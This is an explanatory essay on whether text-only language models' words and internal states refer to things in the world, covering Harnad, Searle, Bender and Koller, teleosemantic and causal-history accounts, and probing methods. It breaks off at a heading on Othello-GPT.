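# Grounding language model tokens in real-world referents: what it would take and what it would change

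## Tokens, referents and the symbol grounding problem

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A text-only model learns from written language, without images, sound or action. Most words refer to something other than words. The referent of "dog", for example, is an animal. Referential grounding is whatever connection makes a system's internal state or output about its referent. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the 1980s over whether a machine that handles only symbols can have such a connection. Language models revived the argument because they produce accurate text about things like dogs even when they have been trained only on text.

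In *Language writ large*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2025) limits the symbol grounding problem to content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, since one can point to a cat but not to an "if". Content words make up at least 95% of the vocabulary, although function words like "if" and "the" appear far more often in text. Some tokens are not whole words and have no referent of their own, such as "-ing", which is a token in many models.

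### From the word "dog" to a prediction

Before a model can process the sentence "The dog barked", a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts it into tokens. Many tokenizers get their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which the University of Washington's *Tokenization* lecture describes. This procedure chooses tokens by frequency, without using any information about what words refer to. It splits a collection of documents into words and starts with single characters as its tokens. It then counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, merges the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Suppose a tiny collection contains "dog" five times, "dig" twice and "fog" twice. The most frequent pair is "o" and "g", with seven occurrences, so "og" becomes a token. The most frequent pair is then "d" and "og", with five occurrences, so "dog" becomes a token too.

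Each token has an index number that selects a row in a large table. That row is a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers, which are random when training begins. The vector passes through the layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all language models. Each layer mixes in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so "dog" after "hot" ends up with a different vector from "dog" after "guide".

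From the final vector at each position the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over the whole vocabulary.

Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty is that token's surprisal, −log₂ p. If the model gave "barked" a probability of 1/8 after "The dog", the surprisal is 3 bits. The training program then slightly changes every parameter (the adjustable numbers in the network, including those in the table) in the direction that lowers the penalty. If "barked" gets a probability of 1/4 the next time, the surprisal falls to 2 bits.

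Tokens that occur in similar contexts acquire similar vectors, so "dog" lands near "puppy" and far from "uranium". The underlying idea is the distributional hypothesis, which linguists proposed in the 1950s and which holds that a word's meaning can be inferred from the contexts in which it appears. The position of the "dog" vector reflects how people use the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that this distinguishes such vectors from the symbols of older AI programs, whose shapes were arbitrary.

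A language model converts the string "dog" into an index, then a list of numbers, then a set of probabilities, which training corrects using another token. No step involves a dog, or even a picture of one. The corpus is indirectly linked to dogs because people who had met dogs wrote it. Whether that link is enough for the token to refer to dogs depends on one's theory of what fixes reference.

### The stages of training

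Running the procedure just described on a very large body of text is called pretraining. Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning* puts the amount for large models at hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, from books, websites and scientific papers.

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good responses. This adjusts the model's parameters so that similar responses become more probable.

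In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher predicted rewards. Aalto University's *Large Language Models* cautions that preferred answers are not necessarily correct.

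After pretraining, developers now train models on more than human preferences. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) divide this stage into instruction tuning, preference alignment and reinforcement learning for reasoning.

These later stages connect the model slightly more closely to real dogs. A rater who has kept dogs will mark down an answer that says dogs have six legs, so the rater's experience affects the model's parameters. But that experience reaches the model only as a preference between two strings of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière still rest much of their case for grounded language models on this kind of training, because when raters reward accuracy, the model's success depends on how the world is.

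### Harnad's dictionary

Harnad (1990) gave the classic statement of the difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, before any of these methods existed. He asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself, instead of depending on the people who interpret them. He had in mind the symbol systems of the AI of the time, in which explicit rules combine and recombine tokens purely by their shape, and an outsider can systematically interpret the results as being about something. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, obeyed typed commands to move blocks around a simulated table-top world. It could do so because Winograd had fixed in advance what "block" and "red" would correspond to.

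Suppose someone wants to learn Chinese and has only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. The entry for "zebra" consists of the characters for "striped horse", the entry for "horse" consists of more characters, and the learner goes from definition to definition without finding out what any of them mean. Harnad calls this a merry-go-round. He thinks the task is difficult but perhaps possible for a learner who already speaks another language, since cryptologists do something similar by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world. A learner with no language at all has neither, and Harnad thinks the task is then impossible. In a footnote, he extends this claim from the dictionary to the entire body of Chinese literature.

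That footnote is now the interesting part, because "the entire literature" fairly describes a pretraining corpus. Harnad did not prove the footnote's claim. It rests on the same intuition as the dictionary example, but a large corpus has much structure that a dictionary lacks, including the regularities of use that associate "dog" with "puppy". Language models are the first systems on which anyone could test the intuition.

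*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) observes that the regress stops once enough of the defining words have got their meaning in some other way, so not every word needs its own direct link to the world. One can then ask how small that starting vocabulary might be. Harnad's proposed solution works on this principle. A system first forms internal copies of the shapes that horses project onto its sensors, which let it tell one horse from another. It then learns to pick out the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and everything else it might confuse with them, a task for which Harnad suggested neural networks. The name "horse" attaches to the output of this second step. If "stripes" is grounded in the same way, then "zebra" can be defined as horse plus stripes and inherits the grounding of both. Someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one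 at first sight.

Harnad also limited the problem, strictly speaking, to attempts to model human cognition, a restriction that later writers tend to overlook. If a symbol system does everything its builders want, as an automated dictionary might, they have no reason to require that its symbols mean anything to it. Harnad still thought grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

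Applying this to language models takes an extra step because they are neural networks. Harnad did not count networks as symbol systems, and he listed freedom from the grounding problem among their strengths. But the networks in his scheme took in sensory patterns and learned names for them, whereas a text-only model takes in tokens. The exemption came from the sensory input, so it does not carry over to text-only models. Coelho Mollo and Millière accordingly speak of a vector grounding problem. In a later blog post of the same title, they ask whether the vectors of a model trained only on text are ever about dogs, uranium, elections or rainstorms.

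### How the Chinese Room differs

Harnad's first example of the symbol grounding problem was a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, and the two are easy to confuse. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagined being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese, but when questions arrive in Chinese, he matches the characters by shape, follows the rules and returns answers that outsiders cannot tell from a native speaker's. He still understands none of the exchange. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

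Searle's Chinese room argument is about understanding, and it concludes that running a program is never enough for it, even if the program simulates a network of neurons. Harnad asked about the meaning of symbols and expected an answer. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) contrasts the two problems. Searle leaves us to explain how a system could understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not, while Harnad asks how a system could acquire meaning for its symbols when that manipulator works only on syntax.

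Searle and Harnad disagree about robots. Some of Searle's critics proposed putting the computer in a body with a camera and limbs. Searle answered that the person in the room would then, without knowing it, receive some symbols from a camera and send others to motors, and would understand no more than before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists Harnad among those who have endorsed a version of the robot proposal. In *Language writ large*, Harnad explains why Searle's argument should fail for robots. A person can take a chatbot's place by executing its program, but nobody can become a robot that way, because sensing and moving depend on physical equipment. Harnad seems to have the stronger argument about grounding, though it does not show that the robot understands anything. Searle's version has the camera deliver finished symbols to the room, which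 leaves out the part of the robot that is in contact with the world.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the symbol grounding problem to language models. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that e can convey. Intents concern things outside language. For example, a person who asks for an open window has a window in mind. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. Since a text corpus contains only the expressions, Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on form alone has no way to learn meaning.

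Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands connected by a telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, which has never seen either island, taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in their messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply with the sort of praise B used to send, and this may satisfy A, but only because A reads a meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus does not know what "bear" or "stick" refers to, so Bender and Koller argue that it can no longer pass for B.

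The bear example has held up poorly as a forecast about language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that the answers of current models challenge it. One reason is that the octopus overheard only two people's conversation, while a pretraining corpus includes plenty of advice about bears. But the argument also rests on a definition of meaning, which these answers don't refute. If meaning is a relation between expressions and intents, and the corpus contains no intents, then sound advice about bears does not by itself establish that a model has learned the relation. Researchers still disagree about whether text carries enough traces of its writers' intents, and of the world they wrote about, for a learner to reconstruct the intent behind each expression.

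### Five senses of grounding

Harnad, Bender and Koller mean slightly different things by the connection they find missing. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses of the word "grounding" in the literature.

| Sense | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing in the world that it is about | "dog" and the animal |
| Sensorimotor | a word's representation and representations from perception or action in the same system | "dog" and a stored visual image of a dog |
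| Relational | a word and other words | "dog" and "pet" or "furry" |
| Communicative | the interpretations of two speakers in conversation | one asks whether "the dog" means the terrier or the spaniel, and they settle on one |
| Epistemic | a word and information in a knowledge base | "dog" and a database entry of facts about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding connects a system's representations to things in the world. The other four kinds of grounding link one representation to another: a word to an image, a word to a word, one speaker's concept to another's, or a word to a database entry. This leaves open how the second representation came to be about anything. They make an exception for logical words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of their relations to other expressions.

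This objection is less damaging to Harnad's sensory solution than it seems. In his account, sensory representations connect to horses causally, through the light that horses reflect and a history of dealings with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that this causal connection then does the grounding, and that the senses are one route for it among others. Both sides therefore require a link to the world, but they disagree about whether it has to run through a body's own senses. That disagreement is decisive for text-only models, because the only link they could have runs through human senses.

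### Four questions that are often run together

Whether the word "dog" refers is a question about English. The word refers to dogs in print as much as in speech, even though a printed page has no inner life. Readers can also take the word in its ordinary sense when a chatbot prints it, but their doing so doesn't establish anything about the chatbot.

An internal state of a language model represents dogs if some pattern in the model's vectors has dogs as its content, regardless of how anyone interprets the output. Representation in this sense doesn't require understanding. Cells in the visual cortex, for example, represent edges without understanding geometry. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claims about language models to this kind of representation, and state that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

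Searle denied that programs understand. Understanding plausibly requires grounded states and something more, but there is no agreed account of how much more. Showing that a model has an internal state about dogs would therefore not refute Searle, and a model could have such a state even if his argument is sound.

Consciousness is a separate question from understanding and grounding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one may hold that a program creates understanding without consciousness, and that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language. Harnad also separates grounding from feeling. In his view, a robot that could do everything a person can do with words and things would have grounded words, but its abilities would not explain how or why it felt anything, if it did.

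## Choosing a standard for when a model's words refer

Two people can agree on every fact about a model's training and behaviour and still disagree about whether its word "Peano" refers to anyone, because they hold different standards of reference. Researchers have proposed at least five such standards for language models. The most lenient depends mainly on where the training text came from, and ordinary chatbots may already meet it. The most demanding requires experience of the world, and its proponents think no current robot qualifies. Anyone who wants to ground a model has to choose a standard first, because each requires different work and evidence.

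### Causal history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask whether the words in a model's output refer, setting aside whether the model itself refers to things by using them. Their argument starts with an example in which ants at a picnic happen to walk through the sand in lines that spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", while Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic.

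Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article containing the same mistake. He has no experience of Peano, cannot tell him from Gödel, and has only one substantive belief about him, which is false. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. But the message is false, so something other than his beliefs must determine whom the name refers to. Following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that the word's history does this. Luke got "Peano" from a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to Peano, and the ants' trail has no such history.

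The same goes for some common nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, they have made a mistake. So "beech" must refer to beeches even when the speaker couldn't pick one out. Putnam explained this partly by the word's history and partly by ordinary speakers' deference to experts on trees.

A language model trained on the article that Luke read receives the same string of characters he did. Characters alone do not determine a referent, but what mattered in Luke's case was the string's history, which he did not know. The string has the same history when a model processes it. According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Koch defended a stronger version of this view in 2025, on which a model's uses of proper names and related expressions inherit their reference from the training data.

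Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge a gap in the argument, which is that Luke belongs to a community of speakers and a model may not. They treat a model's fairly normal conversation as initial evidence that it does belong, and then consider what else membership might require. It might require the ability to draw the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree". Language models should be able to do this, because they are good at learning connections between words. Membership might also require an intention, perhaps only implicit, to use words as the community uses them. Small children seem to have this intention without any idea of what reference is. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have it.

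Two language researchers, Baggio and Murphy, published a reply, *On the referential capacity of language models*. They accept that the question matters, because if "Peano" in a model's output referred to nobody, "Peano taught in Bologna" would be false only under a reader's interpretation, and it would be hard to hold chatbots to any standard of truth. But they limit the argument to names and words for natural kinds such as water. One can trace "Peano" back to a man, but it is unclear what "democracy" would trace back to. "Here" and "now" depend on the speaker's place and time, and a language model has no obvious location. They also raise a more basic objection, which the philosopher P. F. Strawson made in 1950, that people rather than words refer. In their view, models form no communicative intentions, so nobody is referring when a model prints "Peano".

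The complaint about scope seems correct, because Mandelkern and Linzen argue from names and kind terms, and their argument doesn't automatically extend to "here". Strawson's point is partly about a different question, since Mandelkern and Linzen already distinguish what words refer to from what speakers refer to. But it does bear on the question they left open, whether models belong to a speech community. If belonging takes an intention, and models have none, the chain of use that starts with Peano doesn't extend to the model's words.

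Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences, and suppose it is as accurate and fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. They doubt that such a model would have any philosophical significance. By the causal standard, its words would refer to nothing, while the Wikipedia model's words would refer to Peano, even if the two models behaved identically. Applying this standard therefore requires checking where the training text came from, because the model's answers could not show whether its words refer.

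### Information plus selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply their standard to a model's internal states, and to its outputs only to the extent that those states help produce them. The final version of their paper, from February 2026, gives two conditions. First, a state must carry information about the thing in question, as smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke. Second, a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

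The second condition is needed because every effect carries information about its cause, but not every effect represents its cause. Tree rings, for example, carry information about a tree's age without representing it. A representation can be wrong, and functions explain how, because a thing can fail to perform its function. Hearts exist today because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, and this history makes pumping blood their function. A heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. Similarly, if evolution selected a brain cell for indicating edges, the cell misrepresents when it fires with no edge present, as happens in some visual illusions. Philosophers call this family of theories teleosemantics.

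A text-only model can meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote its training data. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also depend on what others have told them. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that models depend entirely on other people in this way, and they call this a substantial difference from the biological case.

Meeting the second condition is harder. A model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and success at that means matching text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for a further function that the model serves by predicting tokens, and they think that training on preferences can supply one. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of responses and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Developers then use direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones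 less probable without a reward model. Internal states that help produce accurate answers survive this training because they carry information about the world, and so they acquire the function of carrying it. They can have this function even if the model is not fully reliable. If the model then places Paris in Germany, the relevant states have failed to perform their function, which is what it means for them to misrepresent.

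The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod found it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether a model has content, when pretraining is what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, since many simple animals have internal states with content. They also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining can be enough in limited domains. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation. Their main evidence comes from models trained on board game moves.

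Because this standard depends on history, two identical models can differ in whether they refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting parameters happen to match those of a trained chatbot. It would give the same answers, but none of its states would have a function, because nothing had selected them. Looking inside a model can show that a state carries information and that later computations use it, but showing what the state is for also requires knowing how the model was trained.

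Images alone do not meet the second condition. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss CLIP, which is trained to match photographs with their captions, and doubt that this training gives its states any function beyond the matching. Other systems attach an image processor to a language model whose parameters stay fixed, so the language model keeps whatever content it already had. A robot body also adds nothing if the robot's successes and failures never change the language model that directs it, although training the model on those outcomes could help.

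Images and bodies are not enough, by this standard, to make a model's words refer. The claim that they are unnecessary depends on text-only training meeting both conditions, and mostly on the argument about accuracy.

### Whether raters select for truth

Cojocariu (2026) objects in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that raters can only compare an answer with their own beliefs. Training therefore selects for text that satisfies people who are in contact with the world, without giving the model that contact.

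Suppose the raters share the mistaken belief that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. They will prefer answers that agree, and training will make those answers more probable, exactly as it would if they were true. A state that tracks what raters will accept earns the same reward as one that tracks the truth when the raters are right, and more when they are wrong.

Teleosemantics grew out of work on animals such as frogs, for which this problem is less severe. A frog that snaps at pellets instead of flies goes hungry, whatever anyone believes about pellets. When all the raters in preference training share an error, no comparable penalty falls on a model that repeats it.

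The objection is about what counts as an error, so Coelho Mollo and Millière do not answer it by stressing that grounding doesn't require perfect accuracy. A better defence is to ask why the raters approved. If a rater prefers "Paris is in France" because she has been there or checked a map, then Paris's being in France helps explain her choice and, through that choice, why the model's internal state survived selection.

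That defence seems right where raters know the answer or look it up, but it fails where they guess or share a misconception. Preference training can therefore ground a model's states only on subjects where its raters are reliable. On other subjects, it is more accurate to say that the selected states track approval. Coelho Mollo and Millière have since suggested that a model's contents may be partly alien, dividing up the world by what matters for prediction or reward, and "what raters will accept" would be a natural example. For some tasks, developers can avoid the problem by rewarding results instead of opinions, for instance by running the code a model has written.

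Cojocariu goes further, holding that only organisms that encounter the world can have grounding. A frog's fly detector stops firing when the fly leaves, while a model's states change only when its text changes. If settlers took a language model to Mars, it might keep suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until their own writing entered its training data. This is a fair description of a model that nobody updates, but it does not show that the model's states are about nothing, since a map of Earth is still a map of Earth on Mars. Requiring live contact would also rule out human thoughts about Peano, who is dead.

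### The invariance argument

A more formal argument seems to show that text-only models fail the first condition, information about the world. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, Bouyamourn (2023) argues that the probabilities a model learns can be the same whether or not its sentences are true.

Let R(s) be the state of affairs that a sentence s describes. Let V be a function that assigns 1 to every state of affairs that obtains and 0 to every other, with V₀ as the assignment for the actual world. Then s is true if V₀(R(s)) = 1. A model trained on a corpus C and given a prompt P outputs its most probable sentence:

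ŷ = argmax f(x | C, P), taken over all sentences x.

The theorem is that ŷ can be the most probable sentence without V₀(R(ŷ)) being 1. To prove it, take two possible worlds, one in which Joe Biden won the US presidential election of 2020 and one in which Donald Trump did, and call their assignments V₁ and V₂. The model has access to neither assignment, only to C and P. With those held fixed,

f(x | C, P, V₁) = f(x | C, P, V₂) = f(x | C, P).

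The model therefore names the same winner in both worlds and is wrong in one of them. Under Bouyamourn's second theorem, even a corpus of only true sentences would not guarantee true output, because models produce new sentences that can resemble true ones without meaning the same as any of them.

Bouyamourn assumes that language is unambiguous, so that each sentence describes exactly one state of affairs, and that training consists of predicting text. The key assumption is that truth values make no difference once the corpus and prompt are fixed. This is plausible, but it leaves out how the corpus itself depends on the world. Newspapers would have printed something else if Trump had won in 2020.

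Suppose, for illustration, that both results were equally likely beforehand, and that the newspapers are good enough that a model trained on them names the actual winner 99% of the time, whichever candidate that is. Its answer carries about 0.92 bits of information about the election, out of a possible 1. This is compatible with the theorem, because the election affects the model only through the text. People who followed the election in newspapers are in the same position, because their beliefs would not vary with the result either if the newspapers were held fixed.

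Bouyamourn calls the theorem an impossibility result, but it rules out only a guarantee of truth. It does not affect the first condition of teleosemantics. It also does not show that a model's words fail to refer, because the proof assumes that the output describes some state of affairs, R(ŷ), and concerns only whether that state of affairs obtains. A false message can still refer, as Luke's message about Peano did.

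The argument is more useful as a warning about reliability. Bouyamourn's remedy is to let a model generate freely and then discard every output that does not paraphrase a claim it has evidence for. If the evidence comes from sensors, the system must also learn which sentences describe which states of the world.

### Sensorimotor contact

Harnad thinks Coelho Mollo and Millière are discussing something other than the problem he posed in 1990. He responded to the abstract of their 2023 draft in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on his blog, Skywritings. For Harnad, a word is directly grounded if the speaker can recognise and manipulate its referent in the world. From their work on the structure of dictionaries, Harnad and colleagues estimate that a learner would need to ground about 1,000 words directly and could learn all the others through definitions.

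Harnad accepts that people can talk about Peano or uranium purely from what they have read, because they already have a stock of directly grounded words. Luke is therefore not a counterexample to his position. Blind people can learn a great deal about colour from sighted people because, on Harnad's account, they ground the descriptions in their own experience, such as touch and hearing. A text-only model has no directly grounded words. On Skywritings, Harnad allows that a language model that was also an autonomous robot might succeed in grounding its words, if it learned to recognise and handle the referents of its starting vocabulary and could eventually do nearly everything that a person can.

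A better test of this view is a thought experiment by Mandelkern and Linzen. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the outside is a text screen he controls with his brainwaves. Over time he becomes a competent user. He asks to be let out, and he writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to agree that Izzy has referred to Peano. Harnad would apparently have to disagree, since Izzy can't recognise or handle an apple, let alone a thousand kinds of thing.

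The Izzy case is only weak evidence against Harnad's requirement. Probably no one could learn a language this way, and intuitions about impossible cases are a poor guide. Izzy's request may also seem meaningful to us because he has a human brain and presumably wants to get out. A language model is similarly isolated but has neither a human brain nor that desire.

Harnad's standard has a practical advantage because an experimenter can test for sensorimotor contact by putting real objects in front of the system and, for example, having it pick an apple out of a bowl.

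### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models do not need to solve the symbol grounding problem because they circumvent it by working on text whose writers had already connected the words to the world.

They compare two routes from a person's question to a set of claims. On the human route, the person consults reliable content and interprets it. On the artificial route, the person writes a prompt, the model produces an output, and the person interprets that. Let h be the person's situation, including the question. The model's answer is sound if

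P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every claim in the model's answer is among those that a suitably idealised person could have drawn from the content. Their example is a question about the main inputs of photosynthesis, for which the human set is light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" is a hallucination, because soil is not in the human set. A refusal to answer contains no claims, so it always counts as sound.

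The diagram accompanying this analysis has an arrow for experience from people to the world but none from the model to the world. Floridi and colleagues do not think that cameras, search tools or robot bodies would add one, because they regard pictures, search results and sensor readings as further representations for the system to process. People, by contrast, experience the world and also answer for what they assert when others ask them for reasons.

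The mathematics clearly defines a hallucination, but it does not prove that models lack grounding. Floridi and colleagues left the arrow out of the diagram because of separate philosophical arguments. Those arguments are strongest against text-only models. They are weaker against robots, because human vision also begins with signals that the brain has to process, and it is hard to say what a robot would have to do for its processing to count as experience. Floridi and colleagues say it is contentious whether a sufficiently sophisticated connection to the world could be enough, and they propose no test to settle the question.

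Much of Floridi and colleagues' disagreement with Coelho Mollo and Millière is about what to call the same facts. Both sides accept that a text-only model is connected to the world through people. Floridi and colleagues conclude that any reference it has is derivative and belongs to the people who wrote the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a state has content is a separate question from where that content came from, and that a person who has only read about uranium can still think about it.

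Under Floridi and colleagues' test of soundness, a claim is a hallucination if people could not have drawn it from existing content, even if it happens to be true. They accept this because they define hallucinations as unwarranted rather than untrue. The test suits an airline's chatbot answering questions about refunds, but it is poorly suited to a system for generating new ideas, which is meant to find true claims that the existing literature does not contain.

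### Referential profiles

Rhee thinks that the other accounts make reference look too much like a direct link between one word and one thing. Nobody can inspect such a link in another person. We judge that someone is talking about Paris by whether they can distinguish the French capital from Paris, Texas, accept correction, recognise the city under a different description and stay on topic in a conversation about it. A referential profile is an organised set of such abilities. People build theirs from perception and memory as well as language, whereas a language model can only build one from the evidence of human practice in text.

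Rhee also describes how training could produce these profiles. For each token v, the training penalty changes with the token's score z(v) at the rate

∂L/∂z(v) = p(v) − 1 if v is the token that actually came next, and p(v) if it is not.

Here L is the penalty, measured with the natural logarithm. Suppose that after "Paris is the capital of" the model gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Texas" 0.05. The rates are −0.4 for "France" and 0.05 for "Texas", so lowering the penalty means raising the score of "France" and slightly lowering that of "Texas". Every prediction contrasts the right token with every other token in the vocabulary in this way. Over many contexts, the parameters come to separate situations where "Paris" goes with "France" from those where it goes with "Texas".

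As evidence that models have such structures, Rhee cites experiments in which researchers changed a model's internal states. Anthropic found a pattern of activity in its 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet that was associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it turned the model's answers towards the bridge. The name reaches the model as several tokens, so the pattern seems to belong to the whole name and not to "golden" or "gate". The intervention also shows that the model uses the pattern, which a correlation alone would not show.

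However, a profile does not determine what a word refers to. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. Before chemistry, people there and on Earth would have used the word "water" in the same way and passed all the same tests, while referring to different liquids. Fiction raises a similar difficulty, since a model may have a rich and consistent profile for Sherlock Holmes, who never existed. Rhee can accept both points because the account keeps the causal chain from things through human practice to the training text. It is best understood as an addition to causal history. By the causal standard, a model that constantly mixed up the two cities called Paris might still refer to each of them. But its profile for both would be poor, which a developer would want to know.

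### What awareness would add

A standard could also require a model to be aware of what its words refer to. "Awareness" can mean the ability to notice and report what one's own states are about, or conscious experience. Most of the standards require neither kind of awareness.

Luke does not need to know the history of the name "Peano" for his word to refer to Peano. To be aware of referring, he would at least have to represent himself as using a name that others use. This is close to the implicit intention that Mandelkern and Linzen leave open for models. They note that some philosophers might say intending requires consciousness. Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions are even further from awareness, since single brain cells can meet them. A model that was aware in the reporting sense would presumably need further states that accurately represent the ones meeting these conditions. A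 model with a good referential profile can look aware from outside, because it may correct itself about which Paris it meant. Rhee nonetheless denies that such a model understands or experiences anything.

Harnad's robot would be aware in the practical sense that it could find the apple when asked, whether or not it felt anything. Only Floridi and colleagues make experience and responsibility part of grounding, so by their standard a system could not be grounded first and become aware later. The drawback is that nobody could establish that a system is grounded without first settling whether it has experiences.

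### Which standard to use

The choice of standard depends on what the grounding is for. Causal history is enough for judging whether a chatbot's statements are true or false, at least when they concern names and natural kinds. For a household robot, Harnad's test is the obvious choice. For a system whose ideas have to work in the world, information plus selection is the most useful standard because it identifies which part of training matters. The weakness of preference training suggests that selection should be based on results wherever they are available.

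| Standard | What one must build | What observation would count |
|---|---|---|
| Causal history | A model trained on text by people whose words trace back to the referents, and perhaps one that intends to use words as they do | Records of where the training text came from; evidence that the model takes part in a speech community |
| Information plus selection | Training that keeps internal states because they carry information about the world | Changing a state changes the answers as predicted, and the training record shows that accuracy, not just approval, earned the reward |
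| Sensorimotor contact | A robot that learns to recognise and handle the referents of roughly 1,000 starting words | It picks out and uses new examples of those things, and learns further words from definitions |
| Borrowed grounding | For reliable output, good sources and checks against them; for real grounding, a system with experience and responsibility | For reliable output, no claims beyond what the sources support; for real grounding, no agreed test |
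| Referential profiles | A model that keeps similar referents apart across many contexts, with a causal chain from the referents to its training text | It distinguishes the two cities called Paris, accepts corrections and recognises each under new descriptions; changing the relevant internal pattern changes its answers |

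## Testing what a text-only model represents about the world

Under the information-plus-selection standard, a model's states can be about cities or dogs only if they carry information about them. Researchers can test whether they do, and whether the model uses that information, by reading and changing the numbers inside the model. Correct answers alone are weak evidence, because a model that prints "Paris is north of Rome" may have some sort of internal map or may have stored the sentence. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, argues that wrong answers also reveal little until someone has worked out what representations underlie them.

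### From probe to intervention

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a text-only model represents where cities are. The test has five steps.

1. Choose a fact that one can check without the model and that the input does not give away. Coordinates on a map are a reasonable choice but not a perfect one, because names contain clues. A city whose name ends in "-grad" is probably not in Brazil.
2. Train a probe. Run the model on thousands of city names, record the vector for each at some layer, and train the probe to predict coordinates from vectors. Then test it on cities left out of its training. A high score rules out the possibility that the vectors lack the information. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the numbers in the vector, leaves less room for the probe to work out the answer by itself.
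3. Run two controls. First, train the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. Even random parameters preserve something about the input, so only the margin over this copy is evidence of learning. Second, give every city the coordinates of another city, picked at random, and train the probe again. If it can reproduce these shuffled labels when the same cities turn up in new sentences, it is powerful enough to memorise answers, and its score on the real coordinates may be its own work.
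4. Intervene. Alter the vector for Paris until the probe reads a position south of Rome, and let the model continue from there.
5. Compare the output with what the altered fact would require. The model's directions from Paris to Rome should now point north. If they do, the information was not an idle by-product. Predicting the specific change in advance also rules out the possibility that the edit merely disrupted the model.

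Many published results stop after the second or third step. Pavlick argues that unless a pattern found by a probe is causally linked to the model's behaviour, one can dismiss it as a side effect. As an example of such a link, she cites an experiment in which researchers changed a model's stored fact about Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model's predictions about his professional achievements changed to match.

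Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to measure how much a probe score is worth. The floor is the score one can reach from simple features of the input, without the model. The ceiling is the best score the full input allows. What counts is the share of the gap between them that the model's vectors recover:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama-2, a text-only model from Meta, represents the coordinates of named places. Their probes predict those coordinates from the model's internal vectors. Garg tried to predict them from counts of short letter sequences in the names. For places around the world, this gave an R² of 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For world and US places, the published probes closed between 63% and 77% of the gap between the spelling-based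 score and a perfect score, so Llama-2's vectors do contain geography that the spelling does not. The vectors don't seem to add such information for places within New York City, where predicting from spelling scored 0.33 and the published probes scored 0.22 for the smaller version of Llama-2 and 0.36 for the larger.

### Othello-GPT

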